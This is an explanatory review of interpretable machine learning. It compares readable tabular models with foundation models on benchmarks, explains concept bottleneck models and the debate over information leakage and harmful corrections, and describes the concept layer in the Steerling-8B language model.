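### What readable models cost in accuracy

Comparisons from before 2025 tended to support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets, using 68,500 training runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

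The competition has since improved with the arrival of tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Such a model makes predictions by taking the bank's past cases as part of its input, without being trained on them. By October 2026, these models held all of the top ten places on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, according to the full ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Conventional neural networks and boosted trees had led the ranking in the original *TabArena* paper (2025).

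| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, predict how often one method will beat another. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that TabArena sets the scale by giving an untuned random forest 1,000 points. By the usual formula, a tuned XGBoost model should beat a tuned EBM on about two-thirds of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on nearly all of them. But a win counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny. The last column measures the margin as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower on each dataset. For a model with an AUC of 0.900, an error 21 per cent lower would mean an AUC of 0.921.

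So the EBM is close to boosted trees, which banks and insurers have relied on for years, and clearly behind the best models of 2026. It falls further behind boosted trees when the task is to predict a quantity instead of a class. Tuned XGBoost leads the EBM by 317 points on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, compared with 72 on the 38 classification datasets. Rudin's claim therefore holds up much better for classification tasks, such as loan decisions, than for regression tasks, such as predicting house prices.

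Averages also hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset, with an F1 score of 0.701 against 0.716, but fell far behind on another, with 0.224 against 0.638. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

Developers who have decided to use a readable model still have to choose which kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not include any black-box models. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) came first overall. For predicting quantities, symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came second and was not significantly less accurate than the EBM. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were too close to rank. The study mostly failed to predict the best classifier from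 features of the dataset, such as its size and class balance, so developers will have to try several.

Some researchers now use a foundation model to guide a simpler one. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find similar past cases and fit a linear correction to those. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, in 266 of them.

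*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) keeps the foundation model's internal representation but makes the prediction a weighted average of past outcomes, so a clerk could see which past applicants counted most. The best version of the resulting model averaged 82.87 per cent accuracy on 55 datasets, against 83.05 per cent for the unmodified model.

Both designs have readable last steps that actually compute the output, but an opaque network chooses the similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their feature contributions don't explain how the network does this. Two applicants with nearly the same record could get different weights on late payments, and the bank couldn't explain why. Using the same curves for everyone gives a firmer basis for a rule that applicants can rely on.

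### Where readable models mislead

Correlated features cause the most trouble. If nearly every applicant with a high debt ratio has also paid late, the model can put most of the penalty on either feature and predict almost equally well. Zhang and colleagues show this with artificial data in which three variables directly affected the outcome. They trained a model on those three, then replaced one with a variable that had helped to generate it. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. Both models had clear curves, but the curves differed in which variables appeared to matter.

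Penalties that push a model towards uncorrelated curves don't fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still depend on each other in non-linear ways, and that when two features are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary. They suggest that one stable model may be enough for automating decisions, but that people who want to learn about the world should look at several equally accurate models. The bank could train twenty such models and tell its analysts which curves have the same shape in all of them.

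Retraining with a different set of features can change the remaining curves, just as it can change the weights of a linear model. This matters when repairing a model. If the pneumonia researchers had deleted the asthma column and retrained, the term for wheezing might have taken over part of the effect of asthma. Editing the asthma term in the finished model leaves the other terms unchanged, though some of them may already carry part of the same pattern.

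Pair terms cause a different ambiguity, even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose the bank uses only two yes-or-no features, high debt and a late payment. The score is 1 with neither, 0 with either one and −2 with both. Two sets of terms give exactly these scores:

| Term, for an applicant with both | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −0.25 |
| High debt | −1 | −0.75 |
| Late payment | −1 | −0.75 |
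| Both together | −1 | −0.25 |
| Score | −2 | −2 |

A letter to an applicant could attribute either 1 point or 0.75 points to the late payment, and no test of the system's predictions could show which was right. Developers choose by convention. Version B follows a common one, which requires each pair term to average zero along each of its features, so that it contains only what the single curves can't express. But the averages depend on who is in the data. The figures here assume that all four combinations are equally common, and they would change if the bank began attracting applicants with less debt, even if every score stayed the same.

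The last difficulty is size. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody can read that many curves, so they sorted the terms for each patient and showed the six that raised the risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the top six were four counts of earlier hospital stays and two drugs. Together they add about 1.5 to the score, but going from the average patient's risk of about 9 per cent to 93 per cent takes an increase of about 5. Each term's contribution is exact, though the six together account for only about 30 per cent of the increase, and the rest is spread over thousands of terms that the doctor doesn't see.

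Models that use very few features can miss patterns that matter for small groups of people, as Chang and colleagues (2020) warn in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, a comparison of several ways of fitting additive models. If a bank drops "recently arrived in the country" because it affects only 1 per cent of applicants, its model will be shorter but less accurate for those applicants.

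### A rule for choosing

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises developers to start with linear models and trees, then try additive models and more complex ones, measuring performance at each step. To apply this advice, the bank should also train the strongest model available, even if only for comparison, and decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for a model that people can read. It should then choose the simplest model within that limit.

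A point score or rule list is the right choice when someone must work out the answer without a computer, or when a few facts provide most of the information. For other tables with named columns, an EBM should be the default, with pair terms only where they clearly improve the predictions, and an expert should check every curve before anyone uses the model. A prototype network suits images that experts already judge by comparison, if developers have tested which image features affect its similarity scores.

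If every readable model falls outside the limit, the choice should depend on how serious the errors would be. A lender that would lose slightly more money with an EBM can usually accept that in return for reasons it can defend to the people it refuses. A hospital whose readable model would miss treatable cancers has a strong reason to use the more accurate one, divide the system so that doctors can check the intermediate results, and publish the difference in accuracy.

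## Routing predictions through named concepts

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. A concept bottleneck model for this task has one part that estimates these signs from the image and another that predicts the grade from those estimates alone. The radiologist can read the estimates, replace one that looks wrong and see how the grade changes. Developers can use this design for raw images, which additive models and rule lists handle badly.

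Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method. Developers take an ordinary network, give one of its layers exactly one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept's label.

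### Two losses and three ways to train

The encoder g turns an input x into a list of concept estimates, ĉ = g(x). The predictor f turns that list into an answer, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). Developers need training examples labeled with the right answer y and the concepts c. The concept labels can come from experts or another model. After training, the model needs only the input x.

Training reduces two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss L_C(g(x), c) measures how far the estimates are from the labels, and the task loss L_Y(ŷ, y) measures how far the answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

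In independent training, the encoder learns to reduce L_C(g(x), c), while the predictor learns from the true concepts and reduces L_Y(f(c), y). The two parts meet only when training is over. In sequential training, developers train the encoder first and then train the predictor on its estimates, which lets the predictor allow for the encoder's usual mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together and reduce

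L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept. Suppose that making the bone spur estimate less accurate would lower the task loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 0.16. At λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.11, so training would not make this change, but at λ = 0.01 the total would fall by about 0.048, so it would. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with meaningless labels on one layer.

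### The first results, on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had recorded ten signs and a grade from 0 to 3. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
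| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, even the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The bottleneck models did better when backgrounds changed. To test this, the team pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48 per cent.

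The team then simulated a concept intervention, in which an expert replaces the model's estimates with the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, because its predictor had learned from true concepts. But correcting the concepts of a joint knee model trained with λ at 0.01 slightly increased the error. The joint bird model, the most accurate of the bird bottlenecks, did not benefit from corrections either. Feeding its predictor probabilities instead of raw scores solved that problem, but raised the error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

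These simulations are optimistic because the expert never makes a mistake. The bird labels also make the method look better. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species showed, so a complete list of attributes always identified the species.

Like the weights in the loan score, the effect of a correction describes the model, not the disease. A model can use swelling to predict the grade even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

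### Accuracy in 2026, and what it leaves open

More recent bottlenecks match the accuracy of ordinary networks when the concepts are sufficient for the task. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on the bird photographs and on 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, then repeats the tests with most of the concepts removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any corrections.

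| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concepts as vectors | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Concepts plus a linked residual | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With the full lists, every bottleneck beats the ordinary network or comes within a percentage point of it. The bird results are less impressive than they look, because the ordinary network here was much weaker than the one from 2020, which identified 82.5 per cent of birds correctly.

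Bottlenecks can also handle text and images together. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) sorted illustrated news articles by topic using concepts that a language model had proposed. Their first, jointly trained version was right 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for the same network without a bottleneck.

High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts match their labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks that developers attach to a finished network. They found that meaningless random mixtures of the network's internal values could serve as "concepts" and give competitive accuracy. For example, suppose a network has two internal values, a and b, and someone labels a + b "yellow belly" and a − b "black crown". The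 predictor can recover a by halving the sum of the two concepts and b by halving their difference, so it has all the information the original network had, whether or not the labels are accurate.

Developers therefore have to check the concepts against independent labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues warn in particular about consistent labelling errors, such as when a labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together. Random errors can cancel out over many examples, but the encoder learns consistent ones.

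### When the concepts leave something out

A set of concepts is incomplete when it doesn't determine the answer. If two species share all 22 remaining attributes, no predictor can use those attributes to tell them apart, even if the photograph shows an obvious difference. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; X | C) > 0, which means that someone who knows the concepts C could still learn something about the answer Y from the input X.

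The table shows that the model limited to yes-or-no concepts was about 22 percentage points less accurate on birds with 22 concepts than with 112. Only some of its errors with 22 concepts are due to missing information. Marcou and colleagues found that a simple predictor given the true values of those concepts could identify 84.9 per cent of the birds. The other errors come from mistakes in the concept estimates, which do more damage when there are fewer other concepts to make up for them.

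Developers can label more concepts, but this is expensive, and they may not know which ones are missing. Instead, they usually let the model use information outside the named concepts in one of two ways.

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) represents each concept by a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single value. For each input, the network produces a vector v⁺ for the concept being present, a vector v⁻ for its being absent, and a probability p that it is present. The predictor receives the mixture

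p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

An expert who confirms a red wing sets p to 1, so the predictor receives only v⁺. During training, random corrections of this kind teach the predictor to respond to them. But the labels constrain only p, so the vector for "red wing" can also encode the shape of the beak without the expert seeing it.

The other remedy is a residual channel, a set of extra unlabelled units that the predictor takes as input alongside the concepts. Researchers call the result a hybrid model. Keeping the named and unnamed information separate makes it easier to measure how much the model relies on each. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already seen in 2020, is that the unlabelled units may also contain information about a named concept, so correcting the concept may not correct everything the model has inferred about it.

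### A true correction that makes the answer worse

Suppose a concept's true value and the correct output are both 1. The model estimates the concept at 0.4, and a residual channel adds 0.6, so the output is 1.0. If an expert corrects the estimate to 1, the residual stays at 0.6 and the output rises to 1.6, so an accurate correction to the concept makes a correct output wrong.

Developers add a residual channel to supply what the concepts omit. Here the concepts omit nothing, and the residual has instead learned to compensate for the encoder's mistake. Training that checks only the uncorrected output can't detect the problem, because 0.4 + 0.6 and 1 + 0 both equal 1.

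The explanation even passes some of the tests that Madsen and colleagues proposed. The concept lies on the path to the output, and raising the estimate by 0.6 raises the output by 0.6, as the concept's weight of 1 implies. So even when an explanation matches the model's behaviour, correcting the model may not improve it. The coverage test would give some warning, because the named concept accounts for only 40 per cent of the output.

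### Two forms of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A is no help in guessing B. They distinguish two forms:

- Task leakage occurs when the model's estimate of a concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does: I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y).
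- Inter-concept leakage occurs when the estimates of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do: I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

One test uses two concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether the first is present then gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 0.81. Now suppose the model's estimate for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present. When it is absent, the estimate is 0.3 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if it isn't. Rounded to "present" or "absent", the estimate is always correct. But the unrounded value determines the answer, so it carries the full 0.81 bits. It also carries half a bit about the second concept, when it should carry none.

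This may not show up in accuracy scores at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes with different values of λ, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the team replaced all the estimated concepts with their true values, one model still got every answer right, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a predictor trained on the true values. That model had learned to rely on details of the estimates that the true values lack.

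The same experiments point to several causes of leakage. It rose when λ was too low, and when the estimates could take many values even though each concept was either present or absent. Removing concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder then has to perform some of the predictor's computation. A weighted sum at the end of the model is easy to read, but it may make the concepts it uses less trustworthy.

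Developers can check for the last two causes before they build anything. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors, from simple to complex, on the true concept labels. If only the complex ones do well, a weighted sum is the wrong choice. If none does, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

Developers can also penalise leakage directly. Moreau and colleagues added an estimate of task leakage to the training loss. The two forms of leakage tended to occur together in their models, so they expected this penalty to reduce both. Poorly detected concepts also leaked the most task information, so the researchers tried to improve detection by replacing the weighted sum at the end of the model with a more flexible layer, which applies a learned curve to each concept and adds up the results.

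### Is some leakage acceptable?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a model unsafe for important decisions. Their example is a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts include the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to grade.

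Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage has to be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it satisfies sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the residual contains everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localisation means that a concept's information about the answer is in the part of the model that a correction changes.

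To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that remains after an expert has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, r), y)

where r is the residual. In the example with the output of 1.6, the squared error after the correction is 0.36, so this loss would give training a reason to shrink the residual.

The paper's main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units, trained with a heavy weight on L_int, identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck without a residual. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model improved more when an expert corrected its concept predictions.

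Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two models that differed only in their random starting values. Without L_int, only 2.0 were the same. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense such a leaky model is less interpretable, arguing that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can explain its answers no more fully than a leaky one and is much less accurate.

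The accuracy figures support letting extra information through. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid model must also have been right about at least a quarter of the photographs that the other model got wrong. An explanation that listed only the named concepts would probably leave out the information that made the hybrid model right about many of those birds.

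*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting task leakage if developers control it and the concepts are incomplete, but treating leakage between concepts as always undesirable. In the cancer example, a doctor can allow for a separate channel labelled "other information from the image", especially if the system reports how much it contributed. The same information hidden in the tumour's grade would mislead the doctor about what the grade means. Developers who need the extra accuracy should therefore put the unnamed information in a residual channel and report its share of each prediction.

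### Why the proposed conditions do not prevent harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that corrections will help. Their co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and, from the other side of the dispute, Christopher Banerji, who co-wrote the paper by Parisini and colleagues.

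They define intervention harm as the average task loss after a set of corrections minus the average loss before them. A positive value means the corrections made the model worse. If we treat the worked example as the whole dataset, the harm is 0.36.

The proof constructs a model that meets the conditions and still goes wrong. Suppose one named concept and one missing factor are each 0 or 1 with even odds, and the right answer is the concept plus ten times the factor. The encoder occasionally gets the concept wrong. The residual stores only whether the factor matches the encoder's estimate of the concept, not the factor itself, and the predictor works out the factor by combining the residual with that estimate.

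Suppose the concept is 1, the factor is 0, and the encoder wrongly estimates the concept as 0. The factor matches the estimate, so the residual records a match. The predictor infers that the factor is 0 and answers about 0, when the right answer is 1. An expert then corrects the concept to 1. The residual still records a match, so the predictor now infers that the factor is 1 and answers about 11, which raises the error from about 1 to about 10.

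In this model, localisation holds exactly, and the shortfall in sufficiency can be arbitrarily small if the encoder's mistakes are rare enough. Yet every correction that changes an estimate makes the answer worse, and replacing ten with larger numbers increases the harm without limit. A real network is unlikely to learn this exact code, but the example shows that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections will help. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the conditions alone can't make a model correctable, because that also depends on the predictor. The proof also shows that choosing the best predictor for the uncorrected estimates doesn't solve the problem.

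### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int tests the model only after an expert has corrected every concept, but an expert with a hundred concepts to check will usually correct only two or three.

In a variation on the earlier example, the output is the sum of two concepts, with no residual. Concept A is really 1, but the model estimates it at 0.4. Concept B is really 0, but the model estimates it at 0.6. The output is 1.0, which is correct. Correcting both concepts leaves it at 1.0, so L_int is zero. But correcting only A gives 1.6, and correcting only B gives 0.4. Either way, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36.

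Verghese and colleagues add a loss, L_mono, that penalises each such step. During training, the computer picks a random set of concepts to correct, then one more, and compares the task loss before and after the extra correction:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after − loss before)

The example has four possible steps. Correcting A or B first adds 0.36 to the loss, and correcting the other concept then lowers it, so L_mono is (0.36 + 0.36 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.18. Training may reduce this penalty by changing the predictor or the residual, but not by changing the concept estimates, which might otherwise become less accurate.

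The first test of the loss used artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones, and covered all 120 orders in which an expert could correct the five. Without L_int or L_mono, 84 per cent of the orders at some point left the model doing worse than with no corrections. With L_int, correcting all five concepts no longer did harm on average, but some partial corrections still did. Adding L_mono reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7 per cent.

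For the bird photographs, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained three hybrid models on each set, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

| | Neither extra loss | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after correcting all 50 concepts | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | not given here |
| Worst harm along the way | not given here | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | not given here | 91.2% | 51.4% |
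| Birds identified, before corrections | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The paper plots the omitted values on graphs. L_mono clearly reduced the harm with almost no drop in accuracy, though both models with extra loss terms estimated the concepts slightly less accurately than the model without them. About half the orders of correction still passed through a harmful state, but the remaining harm was very small on average. A correction could still have done real damage to the predictions for individual birds, and an expert would not correct concepts in random order. Harm was also greater when the chosen concepts left more of the answer unexplained, so a better list of concepts is still worth having.

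### Letting the residual respond

In the worked example, the output overshoots because the residual stays at 0.6 after the expert corrects the concept. Marcou and colleagues address this by having the network learn how errors in the concepts and the residual vary together. When an expert changes a concept, the model shifts the residual by

(covariance of residual and concept / variance of concept) × change in concept

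If that ratio were −1 in the example, raising the concept by 0.6 would lower the residual from 0.6 to 0, and the output would stay at 1.0. With a ratio of −0.5, the residual would fall only to 0.3 and the output would be 1.3. With a ratio of zero, the output would be 1.6, as before.

On the birds with 22 concepts, this model's accuracy rose from 68.2 per cent to over 90 per cent once an expert had corrected every concept. The model still needed L_int. Without it, and with 500 residual units, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy, because the predictor could get nearly everything from the residual. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the network may learn only a weak link between concepts and residual, so that correcting a concept would barely change the residual.

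A hospital using such a model should therefore test it with the corrections its radiologists are likely to make, one or two at a time, and count how many knees get a worse grade as a result.

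## Building a concept layer into a language model

Ten named signs can be enough to grade a knee X-ray because radiologists know in advance which signs matter. A language model's next word may depend on tenancy law, the rules of Python or the tone of a joke, so a concept layer for general text needs tens of thousands of concepts. It also needs a way to pass along information that those concepts don't capture.

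### From Backpacks to Steerling-8B

The earlier designs were much smaller. Backpack language models (2023) give each word in the vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors" and predict text from weighted sums of them. People can inspect a sense vector by looking at the words it makes more likely, but nobody names the senses beforehand. Concept bottleneck generative models (2024) brought named concepts to models that generate data. They added unnamed concepts to hold the remaining information, and training penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Concept bottleneck large language models (2025) put named concepts into language models, using short lists for tasks such as sorting news stories and reviews.

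Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model with over 33,000 named concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, released the base model in February 2026 and a full technical account in June. The company has a commercial interest in the results because its Clarity platform runs on the model (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). But it published the model's weights, so outsiders can test what it reports.

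### Three terms in every score

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses a stack of layers to turn the text into a hidden state at each position. In Steerling, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every possible output word has its own list of the same length. The last step computes a word's logit by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

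Steerling has a concept module just before that last step. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

For the known part, k̂, the module gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts from the Atlas library an activation between 0 and 1. It multiplies each concept's learned vector by its activation and adds up the results. It calculates the unknown part, û, in the same way from 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever is left. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a word y with output vector W_y splits into the same three parts:

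logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the text so far is "When renting a flat, think about the". The output vectors are (1, 1) for "tenant" and (1.5, −0.5) for "location". One labelled concept, "renting law", has the vector (1, 2) and an activation of 0.5. One unlabelled concept has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.75.

| Part | Vector | Logit for "tenant" | Logit for "location" |
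|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Unknown: 0.75 × (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.0) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hidden state | (2.2, 1.4) | 3.6 | 2.6 |

If these were the only two words, the model would choose "tenant" with a probability of 73 per cent. Setting "renting law" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logits to 2.1 and 2.35 and the probability of "tenant" to 44 per cent, exactly as the table predicts.

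The exact sum is weak evidence that the concept vectors are meaningful. If "renting law" had the meaningless vector (−1, 1) instead, the residual would become (1.2, 0.9) and the logit for "tenant" would still be 3.6, now the sum of 0, 1.5 and 2.1. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. For the same reason, editing a concept changes the output only if the program holds the residual fixed, because a recalculated residual would cancel the edit.

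In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version of the module without a residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the last step, so every prediction had to go through concepts. The researchers called the drawback a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters and kept the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the version without a residual levelled off at about 31 per cent, while the version with one reached 36 per cent.

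### What the losses teach

The arithmetic works for any vectors, so training has to give the parts their meaning. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that the training program has masked (replaced with a special blank). It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can use the whole block and all earlier text. Training minimises the sum of four equally weighted losses.

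The language loss penalises wrong guesses for the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels, which apply to chunks of text and not to single tokens. The program therefore calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once among a chunk's masked tokens:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

where k₁ to kₙ are the concept's activations at those tokens. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.71. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −ln 0.71, about 0.34. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.29, about 1.24. The formula treats a missing label as a "no", although the annotating model may simply have overlooked the concept.

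The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the true labels don't cover. If "renting law" is present, its activation should be 1 and its contribution should be (1, 2). That leaves (1.2, −0.6) for the unknown part to match. The unknown part is currently (1.5, 0), so the squared error is 0.45.

With this target, correcting a concept to its true value can overshoot, as it can in image models with a residual channel. Suppose the unknown part matches the target perfectly while the model still estimates "renting law" at 0.5. The residual is then (0.5, 1.0), the missing half of the named concept. Correcting the activation to 1 counts that half twice and raises the logit for "tenant" from 3.6 to 5.1.

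The independence loss penalises the unknown part for rising and falling in step with the known part. Because it measures only linear relationships, it could fail to penalise an unknown concept that switched on whenever "renting law" was either very strong or very weak, even though that concept would carry information about "renting law".

### From true labels to the model's own estimates

Early in training, the model's concept estimates are nearly useless. Training them directly on the language loss could also cause leakage. Independent training, which Koh and colleagues tried on image models, avoids both problems by training the later layers on true concept labels. But it would leave a language model unprepared for use, when it has to rely on its own estimates because nobody supplies true labels.

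Madsen and colleagues compromised by replacing the estimated known part with the true one at random. The probability of replacement started at 1, fell to 0.5 by halfway through pretraining, the long first stage of training, and reached 0 in a shorter second stage called mid-training. They used a similar schedule for the unknown part, replacing it with the exact remainder once the true concepts were accounted for.

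In a test on smaller models, letting the probability fall to 0 during pretraining made the concepts match their labels less well. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this, because language ability was unaffected. The test used a measure called known concept alignment, in which a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words a concept promotes most strongly match its label. The average rating levelled off near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5.

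### Masks as a way to represent absence

Masking also teaches the model what a missing word means, as the validity condition requires. Madsen and colleagues also masked words in users' prompts during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, so that the model would stay familiar with blanks in prompts.

Madsen and colleagues score a prompt word's influence with Integrated Gradients, which moves the word's vector in small steps from the mask's vector to its own and adds up the resulting changes in the logit. If it moves one word at a time, the total is the logit with the word minus the logit with the mask. If it moves all the words together, the division of credit between them depends on how the model handles half-masked words. Training uses only whole words and whole masks, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states that training covered.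 Replacing one word with a mask and rerunning the model would be an easy check on any score.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models like Steerling, each with and without the module. The models had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. At each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained four to six sizes, found the size with the lowest loss, and fitted a power law to how that loss falls as compute grows. They also estimated the loss that each of the four families would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

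| Family | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Limit of the loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces performance by the same small amount at every scale. They don't claim that the concept models improve faster and end up ahead, though the table seems to show this. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4 per cent at 8 billion parameters. The smallest concept models do badly for that reason, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The intervals for the limits are also wide and overlap within each pair.

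The direct comparison covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. The longer range depends on including Steerling itself, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no counterpart without the module. The results are good evidence that the module doesn't severely impair small models. They give much less reason to be sure of its effect on performance at 8 billion parameters, or at the far larger scale of the best models of late 2026.

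A curve fitted only to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. A developer could therefore use small models to estimate roughly how good a large concept model will be before paying to train it.

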